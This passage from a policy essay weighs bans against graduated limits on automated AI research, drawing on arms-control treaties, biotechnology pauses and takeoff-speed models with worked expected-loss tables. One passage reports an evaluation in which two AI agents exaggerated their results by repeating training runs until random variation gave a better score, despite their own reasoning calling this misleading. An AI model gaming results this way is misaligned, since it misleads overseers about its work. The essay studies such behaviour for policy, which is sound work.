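The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similarly broad ban, but it also has inspectors and three lists of chemicals. The first list covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total for permitted purposes such as medical research. The third covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, an ingredient in plastics. Companies can make any amount of these, but governments must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those that produce more than 200.

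The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals determine where inspectors go, and its general ban covers whatever the lists miss. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 wasn't on any list until 2020, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. By 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that member countries had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. They were less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and international investigators later blamed it for a 2017 sarin attack. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

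### What carries over to AI research

In its June paper, Anthropic cited the INF Treaty as proof that countries can verify limits on complex technologies. But it warned that such arrangements took decades to build and added, "We don't have that long." Goldstein went further and called the history of arms control an inadequate model for AI.

The technical objection is strong, because a training run has no signal comparable to a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. Large data centres are fairly easy to find from their buildings and power use, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model. Verification under SALT I had a similar problem, since satellites could count missile silos but couldn't see the warheads inside. A treaty could adopt SALT II's solution and presume that every large cluster is doing forbidden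 work unless its owner lets inspectors check. This would be intrusive and would miss small or scattered clusters.

Anthropic also distinguishes between detecting a breach and verifying compliance, which is a higher standard. For AI, even detection would probably require access to the companies, and logs that appeared accurate would not prove that a company had no hidden chips, however many it provided.

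AI research also resembles biology more than nuclear testing, because the same work can serve good or bad purposes. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty avoids arguments about purpose by banning every nuclear explosion. Governments could realistically impose such a blanket ban on only a few conspicuous AI activities, such as unattended training runs above a set size. Confirming that a company had destroyed a model would also be harder than confirming the destruction of a missile, because the company could have kept a copy of the model's weights.

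The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful precedent for a technology already in wide use. A law on AI could similarly list a few activities to forbid and others that require approval, such as designing the rewards used to train a successor, while requiring only records for routine coding. A broad ban on escaping human control could cover methods missing from the lists. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit than in the chemical industry. But someone would have to update the lists much faster than diplomats added the nerve agent used in Salisbury to the Convention's lists.

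Soviet conduct under two weapons treaties is a reason to refuse an AI treaty without inspections, but a much weaker reason to refuse one with them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that American companies would obey limits on AI because courts would enforce them, while China's government would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty that had no inspections, is good evidence for this worry. But the Soviet Union also destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty, with American inspectors watching.

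Verification may not take decades to set up once both sides are willing. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and it installed seismic stations near the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan that same year. But the methods for measuring explosions already existed, while most of the technology for verifying AI work is still immature.

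Withdrawal clauses would also need to change. A country can leave the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty with six months' notice if it explains what "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026). Building and testing new nuclear weapons takes years, so six months gives other countries time to respond. If AI companies were producing a new generation of AI every month, a country that started cheating on an AI treaty the day it gave notice could be six generations ahead before the notice expired.

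The test-ban dispute also shows why it matters who judges whether a limit can be verified. Van der Vink and Paine complain that the American agencies responsible for this judgement opposed further limits on testing and exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic estimates. AI companies know the most about whether outsiders could check their research, but they would also be subject to the limit. In the 1980s, Congress could ask its own Office of Technology Assessment for a second opinion, but it closed the office in 1995.

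## What do pauses and limits in biotechnology show?

Scientists have often proposed the limits on their own biological research, whereas weapons treaties bind governments. As at today's AI companies, the people who would have to stop were also the ones who understood the work best. Four of these limits bear on the choice between a ban and a graduated limit.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off.

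In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first kind as making self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists followed it.

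The moratorium lasted about seven months. The letter had called for a meeting to decide what should follow, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on February 24–27, 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The participants replaced most of the moratorium with graduated limits. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk.

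The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained forbidden, such as copying the genes for potent toxins, so the guidelines combined a graduated limit with a short list of bans.

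The guidelines came under strain when researchers began competing to produce insulin. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was trying to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again, but the public learned of the incident only months later, from a journalist. Genentech, a young private company, avoided the strictest containment by building its insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying human DNA. In 1978 it became the first to make human insulin in bacteria. A rival Harvard team that did copy human DNA had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England.

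NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that the new version shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed no special approval. Good evidence supported relaxing the rules. The standard laboratory strain of the bacterium survived poorly in the gut, and when NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into it, the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

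But many of the scientists who judged the risk also wanted to continue the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that even before the moratorium, Francis Black of Yale had complained that precautions would delay progress against cancer and argued that it made sense "to accept some risk". Nearly fifty years without a known disaster suggest that the scientists were right to relax the rules. They could not have been sure of that in 1974, when a short pause did little to set back their work.

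### Fourteen days

A human embryo develops continuously, so there is no obvious point at which research has to end. In 1979, a year after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, an American government ethics board proposed that researchers keep embryos alive for no more than 14 days. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

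The 14-day limit had some basis in biology. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains that a line of cells called the primitive streak forms on about day 15, when the embryo starts to separate into layers. By then it can no longer split into twins. But embryologists might disagree about whether a streak has appeared, and a date in a laboratory notebook is harder to dispute. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

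According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, the rule spread to almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research. Researchers seem to have obeyed it. *The beginning of becoming a human* finds that in every published experiment of this kind, the researchers emphasise when they stopped. This evidence is limited, because a laboratory that broke the rule would be unlikely to publish.

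For decades, the 14-day rule on embryo research barely restricted researchers. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, points out that nobody had any prospect of keeping an embryo alive past 14 days until 2016, when two teams came close. Since then, scientists have published at least one proposal a year to move the limit.

In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, withdrew its endorsement of the 14-day rule. Its new guidelines allow longer experiments if local law permits them, the public supports them and a specialised review approves them, according to *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public*. The change had less effect than it might have because many countries had already written the limit into their own rules. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended a 28-day limit, according to BioNews'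 *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, but only Parliament can make that change. The Nuffield Council has also been reviewing the rule. Its director has warned that Britain could fall behind in fertility research if regulation doesn't keep up with science, which is much the same argument AI companies make about competitors.

Researchers can also study this stage of development by using stem cells to grow structures that mimic an embryo, without an egg or sperm. BioNews' *Governance and law reform proposals for stem cell based embryo models* reports that the Nuffield Council wants British law to state explicitly that these structures are not embryos. The 14-day limit would then not apply to them, however closely they came to resemble embryos. A limit on AI training runs could similarly become ineffective if companies improved their models through methods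 that the law didn't count as training.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year, then ended it themselves after NIH had drafted rules for funding the work.

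A series of accidents led to a second pause. In 2014, American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped funding experiments "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later let ten resume. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years.

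In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with case-by-case review of work expected to produce a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. Reviewers considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether there was a safer way to answer the question, and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein thinks the last condition matters most, because studying a pathogen that would never have arisen outside the laboratory creates a danger and offers little protection.

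The department reviewed only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. Unless that explains the difference, most of this work was not being reviewed.

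The definition was easy to misunderstand. The department's term for these germs, "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", wrongly suggested that the original germ already had to be capable of causing a pandemic. The popular term "gain-of-function" was even more confusing, because it can refer to any new or stronger property in any organism. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, shouted at each other in a Senate hearing about whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, China. Paul used the term to mean work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it to mean work that required the department's review.

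Some researchers also objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on expectations. He is right, but such a rule leaves a lot to the judgement of the researchers who want to do the experiment. A law on AI models with "significantly greater capabilities" would have the same difficulty if it applied before training.

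NIH had tried to avoid the problem in Wuhan by setting a numerical threshold. The researchers had to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. In 2021 NIH said that the grant holder had failed to report such a result promptly, which the grant holder disputed. The threshold was clear enough, but NIH relied on the researchers to report when they had crossed it.

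A new policy in May 2024 broadened the definition and removed exemptions for vaccine research and disease surveillance. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asked for a replacement within 120 days.

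The replacement took more than 14 months. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reports that 40 projects remained suspended, about half of them involving tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Probably few of the people who asked for a stop to research that could start a pandemic meant to include tuberculosis.

In July, the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible. An independent body reviews projects that might meet this definition. But in a footnote, the government asks officials to weigh those consequences against the benefits of developing medical treatments, so they still have to make the judgements of degree that a ban is supposed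 to avoid. Lipsitch thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the ban will hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

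The new policy does more than its predecessors to find work that escapes review. Researchers must declare in writing whether their project is covered, and the independent body may check up to 25% of the negative declarations at random each year. If it checked the full 25%, a laboratory that made one false declaration would have a one-in-four chance of having it checked, and a laboratory that made five would have about a 76% chance of having at least one checked. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban does not apply to privately funded research, and extending it to such research would require further action, such as a new law.

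### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that a child born from it can pass the change on. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes an almost universal view that doctors should not edit genomes this way, but people disagreed about whether it should ever be allowed. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended allowing trials to prevent severe single-gene disorders, under strict regulation. In July 2018 the Nuffield Council concluded that genome editing was "not morally unacceptable in itself" (Williams, *Bioethics council gene editing human embryos conditionally OK*).

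Four months later, He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. He had tried to give them resistance to HIV, which their father carried. A third edited child was born later. China imprisoned him and two associates for breaking its rules and has since released him, according to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*. Several scientists abroad knew something about his plans, but the public found out only when it was too late to stop him. Whistleblowers can help enforce a limit only if they know whom to tell and expect that person to act.

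The scandal led to a dispute about what to call the limit and how it should end. The organisers of an international summit that month judged clinical trials still too risky, but called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other scientists called for a moratorium, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts. They suggested that it last about five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Jennifer Doudna, who had helped invent the editing method, preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium would be indefinite and leave no route to responsible use.

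Both sides opposed any such pregnancy in the near future, so their disagreement made little immediate difference. A moratorium also might not have stopped He, who ignored the rules that already existed. Scientists found it harder to agree about research on embryos that nobody intended to implant. *Genome Editing in Medicine* notes that research groups continued to publish experiments on human embryos after a moratorium was proposed in 2015. The limit on pregnancies has held better, perhaps because a birth is an obvious stopping point.

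In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed they were safe. These bacteria, which nobody can yet make, would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary life, and might escape predators and immune systems. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports an estimate that they could be possible in 10 to 30 years. Unlike a ban on automated AI research, a ban on mirror bacteria would not require any company to give up an existing product.

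### The cases compared

The ratings of incentives in this table are rough judgements.

| Limit | Clarity of the line | Visibility of breaches | Incentive to breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA work | Fairly clear: two kinds of experiment | Low, though few laboratories could do the work | Weak: the stop was short and there were no products | Scientists apparently complied until Asilomar |
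| 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines | Clear levels, but experts could dispute which applied | Low: a journalist exposed the best-known breach | Strong in the race for insulin | NIH relaxed them as evidence of safety grew |
| 14-day rule | Very clear | Moderate: records show the date, if someone checks | Almost none until 2016, stronger since | Still law in several countries, though the ISSCR no longer endorses it |
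| Limits on pathogen research | Unclear: depends on the expected result | Low: researchers largely classify their own work | Moderate: grants, publications and hopes of preventing outbreaks | A pause, then few reviews, then a ban on federal funding |
| Ban on heritable editing | Clear for pregnancies, less so for embryo research | High, but only after a birth | Weak for most scientists, strong for a few | Three known births and three prison sentences |

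### What AI research shares and lacks

The automation of AI research is gradual, like the growth of an embryo, but a number can still mark where to stop. Warnock's test for a limit was whether everyone could count it and keep records. A waiting period in days and a limit on the number of operations in a training run both pass easily. An autonomy cap does badly on this test, because companies don't agree on what share of their research is done by AI agents.

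AI research resembles pathogen research more closely when a rule depends on results, because AI developers often can't predict their results either. The history of the pathogen rules suggests that a ban on "dangerous" AI research would cover some harmless projects, and that companies would classify much of the risky work as something else. This is another reason to list particular activities, as the 1974 letter did.

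AI companies have much more to lose from stopping than most of these scientists did. For decades, the 14-day rule on embryo research blocked no work that scientists were able to do, and the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments began before an industry existed to object. Anthropic and OpenAI already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The race to clone the insulin gene is a closer comparison, and one team in it broke the recombinant DNA guidelines within about a year of their publication.

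Regulators also have less leverage over AI companies. American limits on biological research mostly work through grants, which a university can't easily give up, whereas private money pays for frontier AI. Academic scientists usually want to publish, which gives outsiders a chance to notice their work. An AI company can profit from a discovery by using it internally and keeping it secret. A limit on AI research would therefore need a law that covers private companies and inspectors who can see their records.

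How a pause ends also matters. The 1974 letter came with a planned meeting, and scientists had new rules to discuss within months. The 2014 pause had a condition but no deadline, and lasted three years. The 2025 suspension had a deadline, but the government missed it by more than ten months while the projects remained suspended. An AI company could reasonably refuse to join a pause with no date for a decision, but a date helps little unless someone has the staff and evidence to decide by then. Recombinant DNA researchers could get that evidence by testing weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, but small AI models may be a poor guide to frontier ones.

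## How does the expected speed of self-improvement change the choice?

The choice between a ban and a graduated limit depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI capability would rise once AI systems do most AI research. If the rise takes a decade, a regulator can set a limit, see what goes wrong and tighten it, but if it takes a few months, the regulator may get only one attempt. AI companies may have much less time than biologists, who had months or years to tighten and relax their rules because the bacteria they altered didn't help them design the next experiment.

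### When progress feeds on itself

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that has fully automated its research but can't get more chips. It can improve its AI only through better software, which includes algorithms, training data and tools. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, who then improve the software further.

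Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software counts as having doubled when the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers.

Each doubling of software requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so the effort needed for the next doubling also grows by that factor. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to supply it. The next doubling therefore takes this fraction of the time of the last one:

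2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Progress speeds up only if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is 2, the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much effort, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes about 71% as long. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much effort, so it takes twice as long even with twice as many researchers.

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of progress, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's central assumption is that doubling the number raises the pace by only about 23%. With their central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, progress then accelerates gently, with each doubling in software taking about 3% less time than the last, at least until software gets closer to its limits. They expect a much bigger effect at the start, when full automation makes software progress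 between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

Their simulations give about a 60% chance that three or more years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance for ten or more. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with gains from chips and software combined. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years after GPT-2, and its reasoning model o3 about three years after that.

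The initial jump explains most of these results. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast, and fitting in ten years requires twenty times. If every simulation kept its starting pace for a year, their range for the jump would give chances of about 60% and 17%, close to the 57% and 18% from the full simulations. Takeoff could therefore be fast even if *r* does not exceed 1, because a large jump followed by a gradual slowdown could still fit years of progress into months.

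The forecast depends on several other assumptions. Full automation means replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Nobody pauses to understand a discovery or check that it is safe, so the forecast describes a company with no limits on its research. Davidson and Houlden also assume that software has 6 to 16 years of progress left, at recent rates, before it reaches its limit, though they admit that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork. They hold the number of chips fixed, which is cautious because real companies would keep buying more.

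The estimate of *r* is fragile too. Davidson and Houlden start with a figure of 1.4 from research on computer vision and adjust it five times. One adjustment doubles the figure because more efficient training makes models smarter as well as cheaper, but the evidence supports factors from 1.7 to 2.5. Using 1.7 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged, would lower *r* from 1.2 to about 1.0, which is on the boundary. The underlying data are also poor. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

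### Limits on parallel work

In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace of progress by the same percentage however many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. A robot factory that hired every engineer in the world still wouldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find improvements, then install them, then test them.

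AI research has similar constraints. Many steps in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish, and a million agents are useful only if they can divide up the work and learn from each other's results. A company can find ways to use more agents productively, for example by building better software to coordinate them, but that also takes research.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, describes three possibilities. If methods of coordination improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, takeoff goes as the usual models predict. If they improve somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve more slowly still, automation raises the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. He doesn't claim to know which is right, but he expects automation to speed up research greatly in all three cases.

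In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord studies the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to a better one. Some models of self-improvement predict that capability would approach infinity by a particular date. Ord proves that this can happen only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite period, as in the earlier 20-month example. He thinks generation times will almost certainly reach some minimum first.

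A minimum generation time doesn't make takeoff slow. Suppose each generation adds the square of the previous generation's capability, so that *A* becomes *A* + *A*². Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. It never becomes infinite, but with monthly generations it gets that far in five months. (This growth rule is only an illustration.)

A waiting period sets a minimum time between a new model and the research it contributes to, but doesn't restrict how much better each generation is. An improvement-rate limit restricts that improvement but sets no minimum time. Ord lists self-improvement loops that don't need a new model, such as an agent improving its own harness (the software that gives a model tools and instructions). That loop could presumably run much faster than one with months of pretraining, so a rule that covered only new models might miss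 the fastest kind of self-improvement.

### What the evidence from 2026 can tell us

The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

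METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. METR guesses that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration, in which case progress without that assistance would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

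The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks from what METR published, and someone would need that information to estimate *r*.

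Epoch AI tested whether agents could do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips to invent a new training method. Epoch compared their methods with a human-designed one, from a recent paper neither had seen, that has a model learn from its own mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

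Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, though their own reasoning identified this as misleading. Newer models didn't fully match the paper either, even though it was probably in their training data.

The two findings are compatible because agents can make people much faster without being able to replace them, particularly if people choose the direction and catch the agents' exaggerations. This fits METR's finding that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

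Neither finding establishes the value of *r*, which describes how progress would continue after full automation, as discoveries got harder to make. METR measured a company where people still did some of the work and computing power was growing. Even with an *r* of 0.5, a company's progress would speed up when it first got thousands of agents and slow down later, and nobody has data from that later stage. Epoch AI tested how close two models were to working alone, not how much more progress a larger group of capable agents would make.

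Progress can also speed up because of a new method. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% around April 2024, as companies began to focus on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI systems did little AI research at the time. Whether progress is accelerating also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a steady rate in rating points, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given player.

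Trammell suggests an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small model more efficiently, for the same short period and see when extra agents stop helping. They could then test how far better coordination tools move that point. Keeping the period short and fixed would separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

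### Turning beliefs into a choice

Someone who can't know the takeoff speed can still work out how likely fast takeoff would have to be to justify a ban. All the values in this example are invented. A catastrophe costs 100, a ban costs 4 in lost benefits, and graduated limits cost nothing. The limits fail to prevent a catastrophe 30% of the time if takeoff is fast and 2% of the time if it is slow. If *f* is the probability of fast takeoff, the expected loss under graduated limits is:

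100 × (0.30*f* + 0.02(1 − *f*)) = 2 + 28*f*

A ban that always works has an expected loss of 4, so it is better when 2 + 28*f* is more than 4, which means *f* is above about 7%. If the ban fails to prevent a catastrophe 5% of the time, its expected loss rises to 9, and it is better only when *f* is above 25%. The table gives the probability of fast takeoff above which a ban is better, for different losses and failure rates.

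| Cost of the ban | Ban never fails | Ban fails 5% of the time | Ban fails 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban always wins | 14% | 50% |
| 4 | 7% | 25% | 61% |
| 10 | 29% | 46% | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 82% | Ban never wins |

Small changes in a ban's failure rate matter as much as large disagreements about takeoff. When the ban costs 4, raising its failure rate from 5% to 15% raises the threshold from 25% to 61%. Supporters of a ban therefore have a strong reason to work on enforcement as well as forecasts. The cost of the limits matters less, since raising it from 0 to 1 would lower each threshold by about four percentage points.

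Davidson and Houlden's results give a rough value for *f*, but they apply only once research is fully automated. Suppose fast takeoff means at least three years of progress in one year. If someone sees a 20% chance of full automation while the law is in force, *f* is about 12%, which is enough to justify a perfect ban costing 4, but not one that fails 5% of the time. With a 50% chance of full automation, *f* is about 30%, and both bans are justified. If fast instead means at least ten years of progress in one year, *f* falls to about 10%. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still choose differently because they disagree about what speed would overwhelm a regulator.

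### Which limit suits which belief?

Slow takeoff favours graduated limits because people have time to measure progress, adjust the limits and correct their mistakes. Suppose a regulator gets figures every three months and needs another three months to change a limit. At the usual pace, companies make half a year of progress in that time. At three times that pace they make a year and a half of progress, and at ten times they make five years, which is longer than the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

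A ban also gains less if takeoff is slow. In the example, it would remove an expected loss of 2 but cause a loss of 4. It would stop some of the research that could show the regulator whether progress was speeding up. But slow takeoff gives small steps of automation more time to accumulate unnoticed, so the regulator would still need a fixed baseline.

| Belief about takeoff | Limit that fits it best | Reason |
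|---|---|---|
| Slow, with no large jump | Measurement, and a limit on computing power that officials can adjust | Officials can see mistakes in time to fix them |
| A large jump at full automation, then slower progress | Human-only stages or a low autonomy cap | Either would postpone the jump |
| Acceleration through a series of new models | A waiting period with an improvement-rate limit | One slows each generation and the other limits its gain |
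| Acceleration without new large training runs | A ban on unattended self-improvement, with inspectors inside companies | Officials would have no time to adjust a limit |
| Fast, but with rivals who would break a ban | Inspection and security first, with graduated limits meanwhile | An unenforced ban has costs but doesn't remove the danger |

Someone who believes in fast takeoff need not support a ban. If one hidden project could reach dangerous capabilities within months, a ban might fail almost as often as graduated limits would. Suppose the ban never fails under slow takeoff but fails 28% of the time under fast takeoff, compared with 30% for the limits. If *f* is the probability of fast takeoff, the expected loss is 4 + 28*f* with the ban and 2 + 28*f* with the limits, so the ban is worse however likely fast takeoff is.

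Ord notes that self-improvement would also widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. A ban could therefore hold back careful developers while a reckless one breaks it and takes an unbeatable lead, which is a serious worry if violations are likely. But a lead helps a careful developer only if it can control the system it builds.

A temporary ban could also make the eventual takeoff faster. If companies could keep buying chips during a two-year ban, and their computing power doubled every nine months, they would have about six times as much when the ban ended and could immediately run more agents and experiments. A ban that also limited chips would avoid most of this problem but would have greater downsides.

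Other people expect fast takeoff but don't think it would be very dangerous. If graduated limits failed only 4% of the time under fast takeoff, a ban with a loss of 4 would never be the better choice. This disagreement is about alignment and oversight, so better forecasts of speed wouldn't resolve it.

### Would a warning come in time?

One compromise is to start with graduated limits and switch to a ban if takeoff looks fast, but this works only if the warning comes early enough for officials to act on it.

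The recent record isn't encouraging. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up around October 2025, but METR didn't publish its estimate until November 2026. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a few months of scores aren't enough to tell a new trend from one model that happened to score well. But well-informed people had also expected slower progress. In July, METR (2026) guessed that a doubling of the overall pace "could happen in the next year or so". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

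Companies know earlier than regulators how large the speed-up is, but may not share their doubts. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version the company called a speed-up above two plausible. A regulator who relied on the public version would have missed how close the company was to a factor of two.

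A useful warning has to come before full automation. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk assessment for missing the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it. Tests like Epoch AI's could warn earlier, because a rise from 15% of the human gain towards 100% would show agents getting close to working alone. Evaluators would need a steady supply of unpublished methods, since models may have read the published ones. They would also need access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only in data that include the company's unreleased models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that evaluation is getting harder.

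Generation time is simpler to track, because a regulator only has to record when each model is finished and when it starts helping with research. But even an obvious pattern might leave the regulator little time to act. In the earlier example, where the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, the third finishes after about 13 months. All the remaining generations would fit into the next seven months.

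No legislature could count on writing and passing a new law in that time. Congress could instead pass the ban in advance and have it take effect automatically when companies cross a measured threshold. Suppose the warning takes three months to reach officials. If a new law then took a year, companies progressing at three times the usual pace would make almost four years' worth of normal progress before the ban began. If an existing law took effect within two weeks, they would make less than one year's worth.

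An automatic trigger will sometimes go off for the wrong reason. One that responded to a 90% rise in the pace of progress would have stopped AI research in 2024, when reasoning models probably caused the rise. Requiring proof that AI assistance was the cause would prevent this, but METR calls its estimate of AI's contribution substantially uncertain. A better trigger would start a short pause, during which inspectors could examine the cause and officials could decide whether to impose the full ban. A false alarm would then delay research by a few weeks or months.

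Better warnings would make it reasonable to wait even if fast takeoff were fairly likely. In the example, take the ban that costs 4 and fails 5% of the time. With no prospect of a warning, imposing it immediately is better once the probability of fast takeoff passes 25%. If officials had a 50% chance of getting a warning in time to switch, the threshold would rise to 40%, and with an 80% chance, to about 63%. These figures ignore false alarms and assume that a late ban works as well as an early one. This assumption may be too optimistic, because companies would already have the agents and methods the ban was meant to prevent by then.
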